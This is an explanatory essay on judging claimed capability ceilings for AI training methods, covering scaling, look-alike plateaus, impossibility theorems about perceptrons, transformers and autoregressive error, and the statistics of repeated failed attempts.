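# How to reason about capability ceilings for AI training methods when none has been demonstrated

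## What a capability ceiling is and what would show one

In machine learning, a capability ceiling is a level of performance that a training method cannot exceed, however much computing power, data or other stated resource its users add. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have grown more capable as developers trained bigger ones on more data. Forecasters disagree about whether the methods behind that growth have a ceiling and, if so, where. For most of the levels people care about, nobody has shown whether a ceiling exists.

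The dispute over whether LLMs can do original science is typical. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that an LLM could plausibly prove theorems from given premises but is "structurally incapable" of the leap that produces new ones. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the broader claim that anything that looks new in an LLM's output is interpolation within the region its training text covers. Forecasters who expect progress to continue tend to reply that nobody has shown this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the trend will never reach some level. Sceptics also ask the forecasters for justification. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the more bullish Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen repeatedly asks what justifies inferring from the many tasks models now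 perform that they will manage tasks that need real creativity.

Each side in the debate over ceilings therefore waits for the other to prove its case. According to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), the wider debate about LLMs has become repetitive partly because neither side has offered a compelling definition of intelligence. Arguments about ceilings have a similar problem, since people dispute what "LLMs" can do in "science" without settling which models they mean, how those models were trained, what tools they can use, and which part of science is in question.

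### How developers train these models

Pretraining comes first. A developer collects an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors, and cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a text of N tokens, the program minimises

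$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model that has only been pretrained is a base model. Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce what a demonstrator did. Pretraining on human text is a form of it, because the target is always what some person wrote next.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using an automatic checker instead of demonstrations. The developer gives the model a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and samples many attempts. The checker rewards the attempts that succeed, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to them. These steps usually include a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and reads back as it works, so RLVR strengthens ways of reasoning that end in right answers. Developers hope that the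 improvement carries over to tasks no program can check. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people's ratings of the outputs.

In the debate with Tsvi, Demski proposes a separate ceiling for each of these methods. Pretraining alone can reach, at most, what humans can produce in quantity. RLHF can reach the human ability to tell a better answer from a worse one, which is higher because people can recognise good work they couldn't have done. RLVR can go further still because its checker doesn't depend on human judgement. Demski suggests that methods of this family might go as far as the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Demski offers these only as plausibility arguments, but they show why it is odd to look for a single ceiling "for LLMs".

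Scaling means adding resources while keeping the method the same. Researchers have found that pretraining loss falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size grow, and a scaling law is the formula they fit to that fall. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks the reducible part of the loss by about the same factor. The formula predicts loss but not how a given loss translates into skill at a subject such as chemistry.

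### A claim with four blanks

"LLMs will hit a ceiling" isn't yet a claim that anyone could test. To make it one, a speaker has to fill four blanks: which training method, which resource is to grow, which task, and what help the model may use at test time (tools, long reasoning, many attempts). A training method here is a procedure specified by its objective, architecture, data source and update rule, and a recipe is one concrete version of it with every setting fixed. Write M for the method, R for the resource, T for the task and H for the help. A ceiling at level L is then the claim that

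$$\text{score}_T(m, r, H) \le L \quad \text{for every recipe } m \text{ in } M \text{ and every amount } r \text{ of } R.$$

Two recent papers claim ceilings and specify most of the conditions under which they apply. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) claims that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its scale or architecture. Worked examples, document retrieval and tool use raise the effective ceiling. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the prompt as a channel of limited capacity. When a family of tasks is too complex for the channel, the model cannot tell some of the tasks apart, which leaves a minimum error rate that more data, better optimisation or a larger model cannot reduce. Images or an external memory might lower that minimum. Both limits therefore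 depend on what help the model gets.

Naming the method precisely matters just as much. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs are a dead end. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, summarizes the reason as LLMs being unable to learn on the job "no matter how much we scale". But in the speech covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton criticizes "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs. Sutton counts AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, and Claude Code, a programming agent, among systems already capable of true discovery, because they test candidates and keep the good ones. Someone who quotes only one of these positions can cite Sutton in support of either side. Steven Byrnes opens *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*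 by warning readers not to conclude that LLMs can't possibly scale to superintelligence, since the argument is about imitation learning.

ARC-AGI-2 is a useful example. It is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptical forum post, gives scores that are now old. GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 all got 0.0%, despite an enormous increase in scale. Those scores supported the claim that pretraining and chat training, without long reasoning, would keep failing on ARC-AGI-2 even with more scale. Then o1-pro and o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored above zero, though still under 5%. The training method and the use of long reasoning had both changed, so we can't tell from the scores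 which caused the improvement. Nor were the two changes together sufficient, since the smaller reasoning model o3-mini-high also got 0.0%. Still, a forecaster who had read the six zeros as a ceiling on LLMs in general would have been wrong, while the new scores did not contradict the narrower claim about the older method.

Changing only the help a model gets, such as tools, may also change how its progress looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares four measures of progress, three of which sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The fourth, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, followed a straight line throughout. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of setup, but cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data,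 too little to detect a break with any confidence.

Extra help cannot lower the best score a system can achieve, because the system can ignore it. A ceiling that holds with tools therefore also holds without them, and a success without tools disproves a claimed ceiling in both cases. Neither inference works in reverse. For example, a model that succeeds with a proof checker and a thousand attempts might still be unable to succeed alone on the first try.

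### Four things that look like a ceiling

Progress can be very slow without having stopped. The matrix-multiplication exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers grows with n, and mathematicians have been pushing down the best proved value for decades. As METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) records, it fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, whereas the six improvements after 2010 moved it by only 0.0024, to 2.371339 in 2024. On a chart this looks like a wall. Yet the record kept falling, and the only limit that follows from the definition is 2, since any algorithm has to write out n² entries. (This is a record of human proofs and involves no training method, but a slow stretch in a model's scores is open to the same misreading.)

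A method can also seem to have hit a ceiling when it is only too expensive to scale, and this mistake is harder to spot. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* describes an imaginary world whose technology companies sell insertion sort, which orders a list by inserting each item where it belongs. Sceptics there announce that the method will never sort a million items, see it done, and then say the same about a billion. They are wrong each time, because insertion sort works on a list of any length. But its work grows with the square of the length, so going from a million items to a billion takes a million times the work, while a better algorithm such as quicksort would typically need about 1,500 times. The sceptics mistook this inefficiency for impossibility. The difference may not matter for a five-year forecast, but it matters over a longer period because cheaper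 hardware can make an inefficient method practical but can't raise a ceiling. Alexander's example of the airspeed record, in Astral Codex Ten, combines the two kinds of limit. The ramjet reached its ceiling at about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor.

The test itself can also make progress appear to stop. Scores can't exceed 100%, so any curve on a percentage scale flattens near the top, even if the models keep improving. A model that moves from 98% to 99% gains only one point but halves its errors. Progress can also be hidden at the bottom of the scale. If the marking gave no credit for near misses, the six zeros on ARC-AGI-2 could have come from models that were getting closer to the right grid each time. To be evidence of a capability ceiling, a plateau has to occur where the test still has room for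 higher scores.

Finally, developers may run out of a resource. Demski, in the debate with Tsvi, attributes much of the recent pace to exponentially growing investment in computing clusters, and thinks this growth cannot continue past 2030 unless something quite extreme happens. That is a reason to expect slower progress after 2030 even if the method has no ceiling. A ceiling concerns what would happen if the resource grew, whereas a shortage of chips or human text keeps it from growing. More factories or artificially generated data would end a shortage, but getting past a ceiling requires changing one of the other three blanks. Such a change may not take long. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander points out that a ceiling on LLMs wouldn't be a ceiling on AI, because a successor method could pick up where LLMs stop.

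### One success against every recipe

Showing that a method cannot reach level L takes far more evidence than showing that it can. A single recipe that reaches L at a single scale proves the positive claim, and it refutes every proposed ceiling below the level reached. The negative claim covers all recipes at all scales, including those nobody has tried. Fifty failed recipes therefore do not rule out success with a different recipe, or with one of the same fifty at a hundred times the computing power.

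Recent negative claims about AI capabilities have dated quickly. In April 2025 Patel remarked that models which had memorised nearly every known fact had not, as far as Patel knew, "made a single new discovery". By August 2026 METR had listed discoveries in several fields, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

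The proof refutes any claim that LLM-based systems cannot contribute to original mathematics of the highest order. Whether it refutes a narrower claim depends on the help, training method and task that the claim specifies. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the help included an expert. METR offers the shift from imitating human data to RLVR as one possible explanation of why discoveries began to appear. If that is right, there could still be a ceiling on imitation alone. Zahavy could also answer that a proof from accepted axioms is deduction, which the sceptical argument allowed for, and that the disputed task was inventing the premises. That answer is consistent, but it leaves a sceptical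 claim a good deal narrower than "text-trained models can never do original science".

An experiment can also refute an argument for a ceiling without settling whether the ceiling exists. For *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), researchers built a task on which interpolation provably scores 0%, then trained a small two-layer transformer (the architecture behind nearly all LLMs) on it. The network scored up to 100%. The architecture can therefore do more than interpolate, and any argument for a ceiling that assumes it can't is unsupported. But a result from a two-layer network on an artificial task can't establish whether a large model trained on ordinary text does the same when it faces a scientific question. The researchers also acknowledge that transformers often fall back on interpolation where it works.

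### Demonstrated, refuted or open

For any choice of blanks and any level, a proposed ceiling is demonstrated, refuted or open. It is demonstrated if there is a proof whose assumptions hold for the method, or evidence that excludes the alternatives, including the four look-alikes. It is refuted if one recipe has passed the level. Otherwise it is open. The status usually varies by level for the same method. If the method's best result so far is a and its lowest demonstrated ceiling is b, the levels between a and b are open. This range narrows as new successes raise a and new proofs lower b. Often the only b anyone can defend is the maximum score on the test.

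*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes an ongoing debate about whether reinforcement learning, including RLVR, can produce abilities that fundamentally exceed those from pretraining. The paper leans towards a ceiling, with current methods mostly sharpening the search among solutions that the base model could already find. Part of its support is a theoretical result that finding a truly new solution takes exponentially more computation where the base model rarely succeeds even in many attempts. This is a severe practical barrier, but a weaker claim than that reinforcement learning cannot find such solutions.

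A question is open when nobody has proved an answer, and that is compatible with nearly any probability. Tsvi puts the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 below 4% but obviously above 0.1%, so Tsvi does not consider it proved impossible. Demski's figure for AGI by 2030, as Tsvi quotes it, is 60%. Both treat the question as open, but they base their estimates on other considerations. Tsvi believes that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. Demski's estimate owes a lot to the observation that AI companies made major changes to their training methods twice in four years and could do so again.

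## Proofs that a method cannot go further, and what they cover

A theorem is the strongest possible evidence for a ceiling because, unlike a run of failed experiments, it can cover every training recipe at every scale. But a theorem is about a mathematical object, such as a circuit or an error formula, and it limits a real system only if its assumptions hold for that system. In the best-known cases from AI, the mathematics is mostly correct, and the problem is nearly always that the assumptions don't hold for real systems.

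### Perceptrons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. The machine's output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and gives 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights.

Suppose such a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the four cases require

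$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0 \le \theta\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1 > \theta\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2 > \theta\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last line. No weights get all four cases right, so the unit has a demonstrated ceiling of three, which no amount of data or training can raise.

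Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes this limitation. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) gives the standard fix, in which the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on. Each input has weight 1 to the output unit, the hidden unit has weight −2, and the output threshold is 0.5. The output unit therefore fires when one input is on, because the sum is 1, but not when both are on, because the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

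Minsky and Papert knew this, and their main theorems concern a bigger machine, with a layer of units between the image and the output. Each unit takes input from only a limited number of points in the image. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) walks through the proof for parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd or even (XOR is parity for two points). Parity depends only on how many points are black, so one can average the machine's weights over all rearrangements of the points. The sum that the machine compares with its threshold then becomes a polynomial in the number of black points, whose degree is at most the largest number of points feeding any one unit. As the number of black points rises from zero, the right answer flips at every step, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold once for every point in the image. A polynomial can't cross a level more times than its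 degree, so at least one unit must take input from the whole image.

According to Olazaran, Rosenblatt's Mark 1 had an image of 400 points, and each of its units was wired to at most 40 of them. No amount of training could therefore have enabled it to compute parity over the full image. Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for connectedness, which is whether the black points form a single piece. To compute it, at least one unit must be wired to a number of points that grows with the image.

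These theorems are still true of the machines they describe, but they don't apply to deeper networks, even ones whose units each take only two inputs. A tree of XOR networks, each combining two earlier results, can compute the parity of any number of points. In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train hidden layers, and Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training them. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important problem. By 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues were training hidden layers with back-propagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error.

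Much of the field confused the theorem with the judgement. Olazaran's 1996 article describes how people took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon the approach. A university course chapter, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, compares the theorems with the conclusions people drew from them. For example, one theorem shows that perceptrons of bounded order cannot detect connectedness, and people concluded that neural networks are useless for vision. According to the chapter, such misreadings set progress back by more than a decade.

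But Olazaran's history makes it hard to blame the book alone. By the mid-1960s Bernard Widrow, who ran one of the main neural network groups, had turned to signal processing. The group at the research institute SRI was moving to work on a robot called Shakey, and Rosenblatt couldn't get money for large projects. Olazaran argues that the pessimistic reading became official because symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming explicit rules and representations, had by then secured the funding and the authority. A forecaster in 1969 who predicted ten bad years for neural networks would have been right, but the theorem would have been a poor reason for that prediction.

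David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied instead that people can't see parity either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots. That is a fair point about perception, but people can count the dots one at a time, and a perceptron can't. Minsky and Papert showed that connectedness, too, is easy for a small program that works step by step, so the obstacle was having to answer in a single step. Liu explains that the program needs to store only two locations in the image, however large the image is.

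### What a transformer can do in one pass

The same obstacle appears in the theory of transformers. To choose the next token, a transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which reads the results of the layer below. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer input makes this computation wider but never deeper. Theorists model it as a circuit of simple gates (and, or, not, majority vote) whose layers can grow with the input but not increase in number. The class of problems such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on earlier proofs, some of them their own, that any problem a transformer can solve in a single pass is in this class.

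That matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of swaps. A person can follow the list swap by swap, but no shallow circuit can solve the problem for lists of every length unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Tracking the cups is a simple case of simulating a finite-state machine, which Merrill and Sabharwal list among the tasks out of reach for a transformer that answers at once. Another is deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The bound doesn't depend on the training data or on how the developer found the weights.

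It does depend on the model answering at once. Merrill and Sabharwal asked what changes if the transformer may first write intermediate tokens, as it does in a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so a chain of T tokens gives it T passes in a row. How much this helps turns on how fast the chain grows with the length of the input, n:

- If the chain grows only with the logarithm of n (around ten tokens for an input of a thousand), the model gains little, and the one-way route problem stays out of reach under the usual conjectures.
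- If the chain grows in proportion to n, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. For the cups, it writes down the new order after every swap.
- If the chain may grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer solves in a time that grows as a power of n.

So changing one assumption, about help at test time, removed a proved limit without requiring a change to the training method.

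Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result also relies on assumptions: an idealised form of attention (the operation by which a transformer picks out earlier tokens), a small change to a standard normalisation step, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with length. More importantly, they prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Hidden layers were in the same position in 1969. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. Removing a proof of impossibility therefore leaves open whether the method will succeed.

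He and colleagues checked some of this with trained models. The task was to multiply a sequence of elements from a finite group, a general version of the cup problem. For A₅, a group with 60 elements, shallow circuits provably do no better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. Small transformers that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, from 8 to 128 elements. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer without a chain did well on short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. The drop came at longer lengths for models with more layers.

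Forecasters can't use that last result to tell whether next year's model will be able to do fifty dependent steps without writing them out. The TC⁰ theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and for any particular length, a deep enough model may cope.

A proof that no shallow circuit gets every input right still allows for one that errs on a vanishing fraction of inputs and so scores close to 100% on a test. He and colleagues therefore define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy any shallow circuit can achieve. Nobody knows this ceiling for most tasks of interest. On the competition mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH-500, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points. This large drop shows that the models rely heavily on their chains of thought, but without a known ceiling we can't compare it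 with a theoretical value.

### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that writing token by token is itself the flaw. Let e be the probability that any given token leaves the set of continuations that could still end in a correct answer. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If every later token has the same chance, whatever came before it, the probabilities multiply, and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

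$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If the chance of error per token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in a slide quoted by PPC Land.

By itself, the formula doesn't imply a ceiling. Success falls to one half at a length of about 0.69/e, which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 6,900 when e is 0.01%, so each tenfold cut in e makes that length ten times longer. To establish a ceiling at some fixed length, LeCun would also need to show that training can't reduce e below some floor. In posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but maintains that it can't eliminate the problem entirely. That may be true, but a forecaster needs to know how small e can get, and the argument doesn't establish that.

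The argument also depends on two assumptions. The first, stated on the slide, is that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The second, implicit in the definition of e, is that an answer stays wrong once it has gone wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether either assumption holds in systems that work with a verifier.

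It is easy to see how much the assumption of no recovery matters. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses a recurrence for a model that revises its answer over several rounds, and the same recurrence works for steps of reasoning. Let a be the chance that a correct state stays correct and s the chance that a wrong one gets repaired. Then accuracy A changes by

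$$A_t = a\,A_{t-1} + s\,(1-A_{t-1})$$

When s = 0 and a = 1 − e, this reduces to LeCun's formula, and accuracy decays to zero. If s is above zero, accuracy settles at s/(1 − a + s). For example, if a is 0.99 and the model repairs 5% of its errors at each step, accuracy levels off at 83%.

The evidence on whether models repair their errors is mixed. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which models correct themselves poorly without outside feedback. In its own tests, on models that are now old, the weaker ones fixed their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as the stronger one, possibly because the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct. Reliability could also be worse if errors are not independent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a mathematical model, not yet fitted to data, in which each mistake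 left in the context raises the failure rate of later steps, so that the rate grows by a constant factor per step.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, give another argument against the formula. They argue that most tokens are nearly determined by grammar and context, and that only around 9% are "key" tokens on which a long answer depends. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate each and the rest are safe, it succeeds 40% of the time, compared with one time in 23,000 if every token had that error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, success still decays exponentially, only more slowly, and falls to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities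 in their model on a single benchmark.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives the most careful version of the compounding argument, in which the rate of decay depends on how strongly the parts of an output depend on one another. In code, most dependencies are between nearby tokens, so an error tends to stay local and a checker can catch it nearby. In a poem, a word may have to fit a rhyme or a tone set many lines away, so an early error can spoil everything after it. The paper still assumes that later tokens never undo an error and that only an outside verifier can reset the damage. Its proved bounds are also looser than this description suggests. For code-like tasks, it shows only that the extra decay is no worse than exponential, which, as the paper notes, is true of every task.

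The ceiling in that paper depends instead on what share of the uncertainty about the right output the input can resolve. A short story has no single right version, so its ceiling is below 100%. Extra context helps only when the missing information exists somewhere, such as in a database or in the user's head. For formal proofs and fully specified programs, the ceiling is 100%, so the theorem sets no limit on the tasks where RLVR works best.

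The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reports is 17 million lines long, is a good test of the original formula. A writer who averaged one unrecoverable error per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of finishing it correctly. Lean's checker makes errors recoverable, because it rejects a bad step and the writer can try again. The formula would also apply to human mathematicians if they could never reread a page. The compounding argument is sound for a system that writes one long answer without checking or revising it, but developers have mostly stopped using models that way for hard problems.

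### Theorems about every possible model

Some authors try to prove limits that hold for all language models. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination, the confident production of false statements, is mathematically inevitable. Their opening theorem uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They number all the models on some list 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible yes-or-no questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as the opposite of model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as the opposite of model 1's answer, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong at least once.

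The proof is valid, but the truth it constructs depends on the models' own answers, and facts about medicine or tax law don't depend on them. The constructed truth is also computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right. The theorem rules out a list with a suitable model for every conceivable truth, but it leaves open whether a model on the list could correctly answer every question that people will ever ask.

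Mohsin and colleagues then claim that each model fails on infinitely many inputs. Their printed proof mistakenly assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it still guarantees only one failure per model. The proof can be repaired by assigning questions in an order that returns to every model infinitely often, such as 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on. Even so, infinitely many failures can be vanishingly rare. A model that erred only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would fail infinitely often and still score almost perfectly on any large random sample.

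Another of their theorems is that any model that has to answer yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. If it made only finitely many, one could list them in a table, correct them, and have a program that solves the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid false statements, but must leave some questions unanswered.

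None of these results separates machines from people. If the world's doctors replace the models on the list, diagonalisation gives a truth about which every doctor is wrong at least once. The halting theorem also applies to mathematicians, unless human thought does something no program can do. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which derives a limit on LLMs from the incompleteness of formal systems, concedes that this objection is essentially correct. A limit that people share might still be a real ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect AI to stop short of human ability.

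Mohsin and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary facts matters more in practice. If the answers to a set of questions are like independent coin flips, a learner can't infer some from the others, so the number of training examples has to grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. The birthdays of obscure people are roughly like this. The theorem gives good reason to expect errors when a model answers from memory, but little reason when it can look the birthday up.

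The most ambitious claim comes from Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who announced in 2024 a formal proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In their set-up, a learner receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour and must produce a program of limited length that picks fitting behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They connect this task to a problem that theorists already regard as intractable. In that problem, one is given labelled data and must determine whether a short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin flip, knowing that one of the two is true. An efficient learner would settle this, since one could run it on the data and check whether the program it found beat chance. They conclude that no efficient learner exists.

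Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the gap in van Rooij and colleagues' proof to what counts as "the data". The hard problem allows data from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including sources designed to hide their pattern, as a cryptographic code does. The proof therefore rules out a learner that succeeds on every such source. Human behaviour is a single source with a great deal of structure. For instance, moves in a chess game follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources, which they would need to do to prove that no learner can handle it.

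Guerzhoy also gives a simple demonstration that the proof must be wrong somewhere. If you replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels of pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, every step works as before. The proof would then rule out learning to classify ImageNet, which neural networks did more than a decade ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

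Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so data on human behaviour must include functions that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the written steps are in the data, learning may become much easier. Leaving the steps out makes the problem artificial, like asking a learner to predict someone's encrypted messages without the key. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others, which can make a structured problem easy even when blind search would be hopeless.

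Children are a difficult case for the original proof, because they learn human behaviour largely from examples and nothing in the proof depends on what the learner is made of. Its defenders could reasonably answer that evolution gave children the right biases, but then a machine with suitable biases might learn too. Whether human-like AI can come from learning alone remains open. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it can, and acknowledges that we may never find the right biases.

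### From a theorem to a forecast

When someone offers a theorem as a reason to expect a method to stall, a forecaster can go through these steps:

1. Write down the method, resource, task and test-time help that the theorem covers, then do the same for the system in the forecast. If the system falls outside any of the four, the theorem doesn't bound it.
2. Separate what the authors proved from what they conjecture. Minsky and Papert's view of multilayer networks deserved the weight of an expert opinion and got the weight of a proof.
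3. Check which inputs the proof makes hard. Only a bound on average performance, over inputs like the ones people will really use, can cap a score.
4. Ask for a number. If the bound applies to "sufficiently long" inputs or to "some" error rate above zero, find out where it starts to matter for models of the size in question. Often nobody knows.
5. Put a person in place of the model. If the proof still works, it can't show that AI will stop below human level. Then put in a task that machines already do. If the proof still works, it doesn't establish what its authors claim.
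6. Estimate how long it would take to escape the assumptions. Researchers knew that hidden units could solve XOR before 1969 but needed many more years to train them well, whereas existing transformers could start writing intermediate steps almost at once.
7. If the theorem survives all of this, put the chance that the method passes the ceiling no higher than the chance that the proof, or a conjecture it relies on, is wrong. Forecast separately whether developers will switch to another method.

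## What repeated failure shows

When people say that a model cannot do something, their evidence is usually a long run of failed attempts rather than a proof. To judge how strong that evidence is, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts there were, whether they could all have failed for the same avoidable reason, and whether the claim is about one model or the whole method used to train it.

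The number of attempts is the easiest part. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. It then fails all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all n attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is a rounding of −ln 0.05. The bound is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.29% after 1,024. It keeps shrinking with more failures but never reaches zero.

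Rare successes are easy to miss. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, and it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, with 256 attempts at each, the model would solve about 23, and the other 77 or so would look impossible, although all 100 are equally hard for it.

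The value of a one-in-1,000 success rate depends on whether someone can recognise a success. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, a developer can run 3,000 attempts and keep one that passes. A user who asks once and can't check the answer gets almost no benefit from it.

### Failures with a common cause

The rule of three applies when only chance varies between attempts. It therefore bounds a model's success rate in one set-up, with a particular prompt, token limit and set of tools. Elicitation means finding the set-up in which the model performs best. The elicitation gap is the difference between that best performance and the model's score in a given test.

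A thousand samples from one prompt test the model only on that prompt. If the prompt leads the model into a hopeless approach, a different prompt may lead it into a good one. If the model knows the method but makes mistakes in long arithmetic, a calculator prevents them. If it takes the right approach one time in a thousand, a little training can make that approach its usual one. In all these cases, the 3/n bound from the original failures would be correct, but it wouldn't bound the model's success rate in the better set-up.

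Running out of tokens is a common cause of this kind. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL-trained models with the reasoning models they had started from. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, many starting models ran out before giving an answer, which counts as a failure. On the problems where RL had helped most at that limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. On problems picked the same way at a limit of 8,000 tokens, the extra tokens raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, against 65% for the trained models. The token limit therefore accounted for most of the apparent lack of ability on these problems.

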